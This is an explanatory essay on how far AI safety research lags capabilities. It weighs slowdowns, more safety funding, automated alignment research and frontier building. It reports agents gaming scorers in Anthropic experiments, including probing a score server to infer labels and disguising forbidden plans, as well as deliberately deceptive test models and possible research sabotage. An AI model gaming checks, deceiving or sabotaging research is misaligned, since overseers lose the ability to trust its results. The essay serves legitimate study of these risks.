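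The second fear is that a democracy that slows down alone may hand the lead to an authoritarian government that cares less about safety and about its own citizens. The AI Futures Project answers that the United States could speed up again if China came close, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. The Indian Express reports that Amodei wants to protect the lead during a slowdown by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Export controls may well delay China, but they also give the Chinese government less reason to believe that the United States wants to cooperate. That matters if the situation is a stag hunt, in which each side benefits from cooperating only if the other does too.

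Carlsmith mentions two smaller dangers. A clumsy slowdown could provoke a political backlash without improving safety. It could also create an "overhang", a stock of chips and ideas that developers would use all at once when the slowdown ended, so that capabilities jumped faster than society could adapt.

Carlsmith concludes that countries should try hard to gain the ability to restrain AI, and that even a temporary slowdown could make a significant difference. But he also thinks these dangers could become a reason to reject the restraints actually on offer, even while a serious risk of misaligned AI remained. He disagrees with campaigners who want safety researchers to give up technical work and devote themselves almost entirely to slowing development. Even if alignment is very difficult, he writes, it is well worth trying to learn how to make AI safe, above all the AI systems that will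 do alignment research.

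## The case for spending more on safety research

Slowing AI development requires laws, inspectors and, in most versions, China's cooperation, but funding more safety research doesn't. If safety research lags because it is short of people, money and computing power, then governments, foundations and AI companies can supply them, and a single funder can start without waiting for anyone else. If the danger proves exaggerated, the funders will have lost only some money and probably gained more reliable software.

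Extra funding also appeals to people who are unsure about slowing AI development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues doubt whether the benefits of a slowdown outweigh the drawbacks, but they still want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute, at least $84 million a year, about eight times its current funding. The centre could use some of the money to subsidise computing power for companies' alignment teams.

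Turning funding into safer AI is the hard part, because funders have to find work that money can speed up, the results have to arrive in time, and developers have to use them.

### What safety research gets now

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called in *Science* for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A year earlier, OpenAI had pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence. The pledge didn't cover later purchases, so it became a smaller share of the total as the company bought more. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites both the call and the pledge as forerunners of the present proposals.

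In September 2026, Anthropic reported a much lower figure. It devoted about 6 per cent of its research computing power to safety work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The share was 12 per cent for research that AI agents ran. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the company considers these estimates conservative because it classed work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the company would expect its figures to shift if the industry coordinated on pacing.

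Six per cent of computing power can't be compared directly with a third of a budget. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. A company could therefore spend a large share of its research salaries on safety while using only a small share of its computing power for it. Publications are no better as a measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* finds a clear fall in the safety share of Anthropic's published work, but this could mean only that its product teams now publish more.

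Safety research outside the AI companies receives little money. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, one of the largest funds for independent safety research, had just over £27 million (about $34 million) by February 2026 and had made its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million. In the same year, OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing power, according to testimony from its president cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. At that rate, it spends as much as it contributed in about 80 minutes, and as much as the whole fund in six hours. OpenAI also pays for its own safety research, so the contribution is only part of what it spends on safety.

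The companies' own budgets matter more than grants do. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the stock-market filing that Gan uses. If half of that went on research, and 6 per cent of the research share on safety, the safety work would have used about $170 million of computing power in three months, five times the Alignment Project's total funding. Doubling that 6 per cent would add far more than another round of grants, but so far companies decide this for themselves. Six AI and chip companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 that commits them to monitoring their models, independent audits and oversight by a board committee, but Gan points out that it sets no amount of computing power for safety research.

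### Diminishing returns

Funders tend to back the best people and ideas first, so later money usually buys less. If the pace of safety research grew with the square root of its resources, for example, four times the resources would double the pace, and nine times would triple it.

Suppose that *K*, what researchers know, is 10 and *R*, what they need to know, is 12, in invented units. *K* rises by 1 a year and *R* by 3, so the gap widens by 2 a year. If funders quadruple the resources, *K* rises by 2 a year and the gap still widens by 1. Only with nine times the resources does *K* rise by 3 a year, which stops the gap from growing but doesn't close it.

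Suppose also that the first dangerously capable model will appear when *R* reaches 18, in two years. To be ready, researchers must raise *K* by 8 in that time, or 4 a year, which takes sixteen times the resources. Sixteen times Anthropic's 6 per cent would be 96 per cent of its research computing power. That would leave almost nothing for capability research, so development would slow sharply even if nobody intended it.

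If *R* rises at half the speed, the dangerous model is four years away, *K* has to rise by only 2 a year, and four times the resources is enough. With square-root returns, halving the pace of capabilities cuts the resources that safety research needs to a quarter. Some slowing can therefore make a funding plan affordable, even for someone who would never support a long pause. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* suggests moving staff and computing power from risky research into safety when automated AI research becomes dangerous, which would both slow capabilities and give safety research more resources.

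Nobody has measured how returns on safety research actually change as spending grows. They might be better than assumed here while the field is small and researchers are still building tools everyone can use, or worse if each experiment has to wait for the previous one.

### What money can buy quickly

At least some good research has lacked funding. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI said its grant to the Alignment Project would let the fund support more vetted projects without affecting how it chose them. The British government announced the fund in the summer of 2025 and awarded the first grants the following February. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, in fields that include economics, game theory, cryptography and computational complexity. People in these fields already know how to do research,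 so a funder can redirect them much faster than a university can train a new specialist.

Experiments that mainly need computing power can also scale up quickly, especially if AI agents do much of the work. In April 2026 Anthropic described an alignment project that nine agents carried out with about $18,000 of computing power, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

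Extra funding takes longer to produce results when newcomers need experienced people to guide them. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that the Alignment Project gives its researchers money, computing power and mentoring from the AI Security Institute's own scientists. This suggests that the organisers don't expect money alone to be enough, though it doesn't prove that a shortage of supervisors is what holds the field back.

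The problem is easier to see in verification, the technology for checking how another country or company uses its AI chips. Fist and colleagues write that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on it. They propose grants, prizes and hardware on which researchers could test their designs. A government could buy the hardware this year, but if it also expanded the field tenfold, each of the 50 would have nine newcomers to supervise.

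Outside researchers also have limited access to the most capable models. OpenAI argues that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs such models and large-scale computing power. Grants to universities therefore suit theory and new approaches, while experiments on frontier models need either more money inside the companies or an arrangement that gives outside researchers access.

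### Who should give up the computing power

A company that wants to give safety research more computing power has to take it from something else. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether it should come from serving customers or from capability research. Extra safety funding would also slow AI development only if the computing power came from capability research.

Gan models one company as it moves from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. In the AI Futures Project's example, which the model uses, this transition takes 18 months at full speed. The company uses 50 per cent of its computing power for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for customers, and its total computing power doubles every six months. A regulator tries to minimise the chance of a permanent loss of control without taking more than a set amount of service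 from customers or delaying any level of capability by more than 12 months. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to help derive the algebra and write the simulations.

In the model, danger builds up every month the company stays at a given level of capability. Each gain in capability also adds some danger, however slowly the gain comes. Safety knowledge reduces both kinds. A stock of knowledge *S* multiplies all later danger by e^(−*S*), so each increase of about 0.69 in *S* halves the remaining danger.

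Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, because staff learn from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share. If *s* is that share in per cent, the speed of learning relative to the starting point is ½ + ½√(*s*/5). Doubling the share from 5 to 10 per cent raises the speed by only about a fifth, and quadrupling it to 20 per cent raises the speed by half. These returns are even lower than in the illustration above.

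Taking computing power for safety research from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers does not. Because the company's stock of chips keeps growing, halving the share for capability research delays the end of the 18-month period by only 4.1 months. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but it also keeps the company at each dangerous level for longer. In the main case, a unit of computing power taken from capability research reduces danger by 25 per cent more than a unit taken from customers. This advantage disappears if safety productivity is below about a sixth of what Gan assumes, because researchers then learn too little during the delay to make up for the longer exposure.

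Delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for the finished system and for the chips that capability research no longer needs. If customers could use all those chips at once, they would lose a lot by waiting, so the computing power for safety should come from them rather than from capability research. If they could use none of the chips, they would lose little, and capability research should contribute too. The switch happens at about 63.5 per cent, with capability research contributing only if customers would end up with a smaller share of the company's computing power after development finishes.

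That threshold depends on how the company initially divides its computing power. If capability research takes more than about 64 per cent, a small cut to it causes so little delay that it is the better place to take computing power from, however much customers could use later. Anthropic's filing indicates that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers. From these figures, Gan concludes that the computing power for extra safety research should come from capability research, since customers already want more than the company can supply. The conclusion is tentative because the 73 per cent includes free users and the company's own internal use, and the equivalent minimum for 2025 was 62 per cent, just below the 64 per cent mark.

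The chance of catastrophe also depends on the amount of safety research. As customers give up more computing power, each further unit is a greater loss to them, so larger safety programmes take more of their computing power from capability research. The table shows the chance of catastrophe under the best rules Gan tested. At full speed, the chance is 75 per cent.

| Service that customers may lose | Only customers give up computing power | Research may be cut too, and customers can use all the freed chips | Research may be cut too, and customers can use none of them |
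|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

With the smallest safety research programme, also slowing capability research improves the result by less than one percentage point. More safety research and slower development are close substitutes in that case, and a regulator could choose the first without the second. With the largest programme, slowing capability research cuts the remaining risk from 30 per cent to 21 or even 14.5 per cent. A regulator who wants the risk that low can't achieve it by taking computing power only from customers.

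Timing also makes a large difference. If the company keeps safety's share of computing power constant at about 15 per cent, the highest level that the smallest programme allows, the risk is 57.7 per cent. The risk falls to 51 per cent under the better rule, which starts with more than a third of all computing power in safety and returns to 5 per cent by the middle of the capability range. Starting early helps because the knowledge gained protects against more of the danger still to come, and because customers lose less while the models are weaker and the company has fewer chips.

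This advice conflicts with the AI Futures Project's preference for gaining time late, and it depends on early knowledge remaining useful. Spending heavily now would be a mistake if studying today's models turns out to be as unhelpful as Amodei thinks studying 2023's models was. Gan calculates that favouring safety more strongly later could be better only if safety productivity more than tripled over the period.

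The regulator does not need to know in advance how productive safety research will be. In Gan's tests, a constant split chosen beforehand did almost as well as one chosen with that knowledge, falling short by at most 0.3 percentage points. The exception is safety research that also advances capabilities, because failing to anticipate this could worsen the result by up to 5.9 points with the smallest programme.

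None of these percentages is a forecast, because the 75 per cent is an assumption from the AI Futures Project's example. If the risk at full speed is instead 25 per cent, the same approach reduces it to 14 per cent. The model's most important assumption may be that the danger ends once the company has built the expert-level system. If the danger continues afterwards, one of the fixed rules leaves the chance of catastrophe at about 99 per cent.

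### Whether safety research speeds up capabilities

Some critics believe that funding safety research makes the problem worse. AI companies want models that follow instructions and work reliably, and much alignment research is meant to produce them. Supporters also say the research helps adoption. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, called trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption and said that alignment research "tackles this head-on", according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. Wider adoption brings revenue, which companies spend on chips for the next model. A few critics conclude that people should stop doing this research, or at least stop publishing it.

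The objection that safety research can advance capabilities is correct, but it counts against more funding only if the effect is large enough to cancel the benefit. In the earlier illustration, quadrupling the resources raised *K* by 2 a year instead of 1, with a dangerous model two years away. If the extra research also sped up capabilities by 5 per cent, the model would arrive about five weeks sooner, and *K* would have risen by 3.8 by then, compared with 2 without the extra money. The extra research would have to double the pace of capabilities to cancel its own benefit.

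An effect that large seems unlikely for the field as a whole. If ten people work on capabilities for every one who works on safety, and they are equally good, moving all the safety researchers into capability research would increase its workforce by 10 per cent. If the pace of research grows with the square root of the workforce, that would speed it up by about 5 per cent. Safety researchers who keep working on safety should speed it up by less.

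But these are averages, and a single method that makes models much easier to use could be worth more to a company than years of ordinary capability research. The arithmetic also leaves out the revenue from products that people trust. It therefore gives good reason to fund the field, but much less reason to fund every project labeled safety research.

Public money does more good when it funds safety research that companies have less reason to pay for themselves. Companies already have a commercial reason to make their products reliable, but less reason to study problems that will appear only in much stronger systems, because solving those problems earns nothing today. These problems are also harder to study before the systems exist. According to Business Today, OpenAI made a similar case for independent research, which can pursue ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's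 roadmap". OpenAI also wanted to support work that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped scaling.

If governments required companies to spend a minimum on safety or limited their spending on capabilities, companies would gain by relabelling capability research as safety research, and the two would become harder to tell apart. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for such a limit. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research, and they would largely ignore work that uses little computing power. Their definition exempts narrow safety work, but they suggest dropping the exemption if regulators find it too hard to judge what qualifies. Companies could then no longer use the exemption to avoid the limit, but safety researchers would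 have to compete with capability researchers for the same limited computing power.

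## The case for having AI do the safety research

Training a good safety researcher takes years, while a company with spare chips can start another copy of an AI system in minutes. Supporters of automated alignment research, in which AI systems do much or all of the work, think safety research can keep up with capabilities only if it uses these copies. AI is already taking over parts of capability research. If safety research still depends on a few hundred people once AI does most of the capability work, it will fall further behind, however good they are.

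Carlsmith gives the fullest version of this argument in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He describes two feedback loops, one in which more capable AI systems speed up capabilities research and another in which they speed up safety research. If only the first loop gets going, safety researchers will probably run out of time, unless little safety work remains or governments slow development a great deal. Carlsmith worries that large slowdowns will be hard to achieve, so he thinks much depends on whether developers can safely automate alignment research.

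Before June 2026, the AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 working days for every human working day, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). But running time is a poor measure of research. When the agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in over half the time, and the agents did very little high-level planning.

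### The plan since 2023

In July 2023, OpenAI made automating alignment research its main plan for aligning superintelligence. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. The company admitted it had no way to control a superintelligence. Its training methods relied on people judging a model's behaviour, and people could not do that reliably for a model much smarter than themselves. The team gave itself four years to solve the problem.

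OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the computing power OpenAI had pledged. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, now works at Anthropic.

In 2023 OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher. It now aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would also make models more capable, and argues that such a system could work on safety too. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached an intermediate goal, a "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI concedes that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

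The other large developers expect something similar. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, predicted in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was a few years away (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026). Anthropic has run experiments with automated alignment researchers. According to Scientific American, it would also like the world to have the option of slowing down so that alignment research can keep up. Some people hope that self-improving AI will produce a breakthrough in alignment, but many safety experts fear the self-improvement itself (Fortune, 2026).

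### The steps of the plan

The plan starts with a model about as good at alignment research as the best human experts. Leike called such a system a minimum viable product for alignment, after the business term for the simplest version of a product good enough to use. Developers would have to make it safe as well as capable, and OpenAI's 2023 plan split this job into training, validation and stress tests. In training, other AI systems would help people grade research that they struggle to grade alone, a method called scalable oversight. In validation, the team would search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. In the stress tests, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to check that its methods caught them.

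Next, the automated researchers would work on questions that people can test. Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. Some work has a score, such as how often a model cheats. Much of the rest resembles biology or physics, where researchers run experiments and see which explanation best predicts the results. People can judge what he calls conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it. One example is an overall strategy for keeping a superintelligence under control, which nobody can try out in advance. Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating work that people can check by experiment or mathematics.

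The results would help people judge the work they can't test. To find out whether a debate between AI systems helps people find the truth, researchers can take questions whose answers they know, have one system argue for the right answer and another for a wrong one, and see which side convinces a judge who doesn't know the answer. They can also test whether a model trained on easy physics problems does good work on harder ones that people can still mark. If it does, they have some reason to rely on it for problems too hard for them to mark. This reasoning fails if the model deliberately misleads them about how it will behave later.

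After a great many such experiments, developers would know which methods to rely on and could let the automated researchers take on conceptual work. The developers and automated researchers would together align a stronger system, which would help align the next. People might still supervise throughout. Carlsmith distinguishes this process from a "hand-off", after which human work no longer makes the research safer or better.

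### The circularity objection

AI systems can help with alignment only if people trust them, but trusting them seems to require solving alignment first. Transformer calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. If the first automated researcher has unnoticed faults, it may pass them on to its successors. Transformer compares this to the telephone game, since an instruction to check work carefully could gradually turn into an instruction to make it look carefully checked.

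Supporters reply that the first automated researcher is much easier to align than a superintelligence. Carlsmith argues that it is at least no harder, because people who could align a superintelligence could also align a weaker system. Anyone who thinks humans could solve the whole problem unaided should therefore also think they could build the first automated researcher. It is probably much easier, because people would be judging the kind of work they do themselves, and the system would have a limited ability to fool them. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes an alibi because the suspect could hardly have invented so many consistent details, though a superintelligent suspect could have.

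People may not need a deep theory of alignment before they build an AI alignment researcher, just as they could perhaps build an AI physicist without doing much physics. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they can do it mainly by running more experiments of the kind they already run.

These replies deal with the charge that the plan is circular, but building automated safety researchers could be easier than aligning a superintelligence and still be too hard. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously. A model might sabotage its research or hold back its best work. Alignment is also a young field, with few experts and few good examples to train on. Even if a developer builds the automated researchers, it might give them too little time or computing power, as OpenAI apparently did with its human researchers.

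The plan also requires AI to become useful for alignment before it becomes too dangerous to use. Carlsmith expects any system that could cause a loss of control to also be capable of expert-level alignment research. If he is right, somebody will probably have a suitable system for at least a while before people lose control. But the length of that period doesn't follow from the argument, and a few weeks might not be enough.

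### Anthropic's April 2026 experiment

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes AI agents that worked on an open alignment problem with little human help. The problem is how a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, which people will have to do if they ever supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. In the experiment, a small language model stood in for the people and labelled training examples, often wrongly. A model eight times larger learned from its labels.

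The researchers measured how much of the larger model's potential survived the bad teaching:

Performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and the student would be right 80 per cent of the time if it had learned from correct labels. A student that reaches 70 per cent has recovered half the gap, for a score of 0.5.

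The three tasks were to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, to recognise correct maths solutions, and to recognise correct computer programs. The agents did their research on the chat task, and the researchers kept the other two for later tests. As a baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task. Their best result was 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own workspace, a vague suggestion about where to start, and access to a server that scored its attempts. They shared findings and code, and nobody told them how to organise their work. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours, at about $22 per agent-hour. Most of their ideas were simple and intuitive, but the researchers found some of them alien. One of these, which scored 0.75, was to examine how the student model grouped the training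 examples internally, keep the half whose labels fitted that grouping best, and train the student only on those.

Giving the agents different starting points helped a lot. Without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human result, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Prescribing a fixed workflow also hurt results, because agents left to themselves would run quick tests of an idea before committing many resources to it.

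The comparison with people overstates how well the agents did. The two researchers had a week to tune existing methods, while the agents had 800 hours to invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Their results on new tasks are more informative. Their best method, with its settings adjusted but its design unchanged, scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on programs. Another leading method scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at judging programs.

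Wen and colleagues also tested a single method in the system Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the student, the score rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect they measured the model's preferences too crudely. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but it scored 0.78 in the original experiment, well short of 0.97.

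The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On the programming task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the correct labels. The researchers caught and disqualified these attempts.

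Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single objective score, but acknowledges that most alignment problems are much less tidy. It hopes that success on this one would help with the others. If weak supervisors could reliably train strong models, people could use the same method to train agents for research that has no score.

### Anthropic's August 2026 experiment

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents the more practical job of repairing ten common alignment failures in small, openly available models, one failure at a time (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, starting from a survey of earlier research that other agents had compiled. An agent would propose a method, write a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and train the model for about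 half an hour on one chip. It was not allowed to use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and another AI system checked its code before each run.

The agents tried to raise a combined score on three to five tests of the failure. The score was the geometric mean of the share of possible improvement that a method achieved on each test, so a method that achieved 90 per cent on two tests and nothing on a third would score zero. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.

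They also collected ideas from human researchers on seven of the failures. The table gives the agents' best score for each failure and how long they took to beat the best human idea.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of possible improvement | Hours to beat the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 0.0 |
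| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that the user has disguised | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% | No human ideas |
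| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | No human ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | No human ideas |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 7.4 |

On all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's results on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to larger models, which were 1.8 to 4.7 times the original size. For example, the agents developed the deception method on a version of Google's Gemma with about two billion parameters, and it worked on a version 4.5 times larger. When another AI system tried to provoke the failures in open-ended conversations, the repaired models did better in almost every case.

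The human ideas came from 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas and could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures where the two were compared, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a person cost $150.

But the people had to submit their ideas untested, while each of the agents' results was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well partly by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, which is perhaps unsurprising for untested ideas. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison, but see it as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods,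 and people refine those methods.

The agents did about equally well whether or not they started from a human idea. They still relied on human research, because all of them read the same survey of the literature. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods followed one existing approach. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in a single run on sycophancy, the score fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent.

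For all ten failures, the repaired models became worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The model repaired for reward hacking, which has the best score in the table, also lost ten points in maths. These models passed the capability check because it would usually miss a drop of less than about 11 points, and Chen and colleagues accept that it can rule out only a collapse. They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result.

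A smaller test came closer to the real plan, in which AI helps to align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and needed only about 2,400 examples. The model trained on this data achieved 65 per cent of the possible improvement in an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit used to measure the improvement.

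### How automation could widen the lag

In both experiments the agents had a score to aim at. Capability researchers usually have one too, and if AI can do more of their work than of safety researchers' work, automation will increase the lag. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives a rough idea of by how much. If machines do a share *p* of a job instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job gets done 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast.

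Suppose that AI can instantly do 80 per cent of safety work and 95 per cent of capability work. Safety work that used to take 100 days would then take 20, so safety research would go 5 times as fast. Capability work that used to take 100 days would take 5, so capability research would go 20 times as fast. Relative to safety research, capability research would move four times as fast as it did before.

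This could leave safety researchers less prepared, as the invented numbers used earlier for funding illustrate. *K* is what researchers know, *R* is what they need to know, and the first dangerously capable model appears when *R* reaches 18. Without automation, *R* rises by 3 a year and takes two years to get from 12 to 18, while *K* rises by 1 a year, from 10 to 12. With automation, *R* rises by 60 a year and reaches 18 in about five weeks. *K* rises five times as fast as before, by 5 a year, but reaches only 10.5 in that time. To get *K* to 18 in time, safety researchers would have to work 80 times as fast as they do without automation, which means AI would have to do 98.75 per cent of their work.

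If automation sped up both kinds of research equally, *K* would reach 12 however large the speedup, because safety researchers would do the same amount of work in less time. So automation improves readiness only if it speeds up safety research more than capability research, or if developers slow capability research enough to give the automated safety researchers more time.

This simplifies real research, because AI systems take time to do anything and experiments need chips. The speedup also depends heavily on how much work is left to people. If they still had to do 10 per cent of capability work instead of 5, capability research would speed up 10 times instead of 20. But OpenAI expects the same general pattern in its own work, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more of its researchers' effort and becoming the important bottlenecks. It thinks computing power may limit progress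 more as other bottlenecks shrink.

### Whether safety is harder to automate

The main reason to expect safety to be harder is that people can measure capability better. Chan and colleagues point out that a model may hide its misbehaviour, which makes it difficult to tell whether safety is improving. A model has much less reason to hide that it can write software. Conceptual research is harder still, because people have only their own judgement to rely on. Philosophers and futurists, for example, have argued for a long time without settling much. Carlsmith believes that building a safe superintelligence will require some conceptual research.

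Mistakes are also more serious in safety research. If an automated researcher cheats on a capability project, the training run fails and the developer tries again, but the developer might not get another chance if the researcher leaves a serious flaw in the case that a dangerous model is safe.

Feedback could also become slower. The agents in the August experiment could test hundreds of methods because each took half an hour to train. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days, so researchers would need many long runs to study them. Other failures have no test, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities.

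Carlsmith gives several reasons for more optimism. Much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, and in some ways it is unusually easy. Researchers can look inside a model, change it, and run thousands of tests at computer speed, which biologists can't do with mice. The experiments also often need less computing power than capability research, so safety research could speed up more than capability research if chips become the main limit on AI research. This advantage would shrink if researchers had to retrain large models from scratch to find out what makes them unsafe.

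Companies also have strong commercial reasons to solve some of the same problems. An agent that cheats on its tests or flatters its users is also a problem for capability research and for any business that uses it. Methods that make AI reliable at hard-to-grade work, such as planning a strategy or looking for a cure for cancer, might also help safety research. But they could come late. Carlsmith thinks developers may automate capability research first and turn to sciences like biology only after most of the time for alignment work has passed.

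Even conceptual research might be easier for AI than it looks, since it doesn't require waiting for experiments. Carlsmith finds current models decent at philosophy and useful for thinking through conceptual problems. The April experiment also gives some reason to think that agents can make up for poor judgement about which ideas are promising by trying many of them. But this works only where a test can identify the good ideas, so it would help conceptual research least.

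There is little direct evidence about whether AI will speed up safety or capabilities research more. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether AI raises the productivity of safety teams as much as that of other teams. They want companies to test AI systems on both kinds of research and survey staff. Randomised trials, which compare people working with and without AI, would also help but require much more effort. At Anthropic, safety's share of computing power was twice as high in research run by AI agents as in the company's research overall, which is mildly encouraging. Anthropic's safety researchers therefore seem at least as willing as their colleagues to hand work to agents, although computing power doesn't measure how much anyone learns from that work.

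## The case for continuing to build at the frontier

The AI agents that did alignment research for Anthropic in 2026 were commercial models that had to be built before they could help. Some people who accept that safety research lags therefore want developers to keep building. They argue that researchers can learn to make powerful AI safe only by working with powerful AI, and that if careful companies stop, careless ones will continue. These two claims are independent. If every developer in the world stopped, careless rivals would no longer be a concern, but researchers would still have only existing models to study.

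### Learning safety from capable models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is an early statement of the first claim. It starts from the idea that scientists rarely make fast progress without close contact with what they study, and gives several reasons why safety researchers need large models in particular. Some of the worst dangers might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods don't work on small models. Debate between AI systems, for example, requires models that can argue well. Researchers also need to know how their methods hold up as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only experiments on them will produce convincing evidence.

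In 2023, Evan Hubinger was building a version of Claude with an open goal, to be helpful, and a hidden one, to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to see whether standard training would remove the deception. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested training might destroy it because deceiving people is inefficient. Hubinger thought this might be true only of crude deception. Settling that question requires a model that can deceive people skilfully.

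In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote that until AI reaches roughly human level, staying close to the frontier is "perhaps our top priority", subject to safety constraints that could be very demanding. He was giving a personal view, not company policy. He thought one botched training run or missed technique could take away most of the company's chance to contribute. In the next period of his plan, human-level AI does much of the safety research, so a company that falls behind early would not have the models it needs. The main problems have to be solved before models are broadly superhuman, because after that developers would be unlikely to recover from a major error.

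Opponents of a pause used the same reasoning in 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest public model. They predicted three harms:

- Alignment research would get worse, because researchers could test their ideas only on models like GPT-4, which developers could already align fairly well.
- Capabilities would jump when the pause ended. If chips kept doubling in value for money every two and a half years, as they had since 2006, developers would get 16 times as much computing for their money after ten years. A sudden jump would leave them little time to notice faults and correct them.
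- Research would move underground or to countries with looser rules, and the least cautious researchers would be the first to go.

The design of the pause determines how serious the second and third harms are. Barnett and Scher's Halt is worldwide and includes controls on chips, so it would reduce both if countries kept to it. Only the first harm would remain under a perfectly enforced pause.

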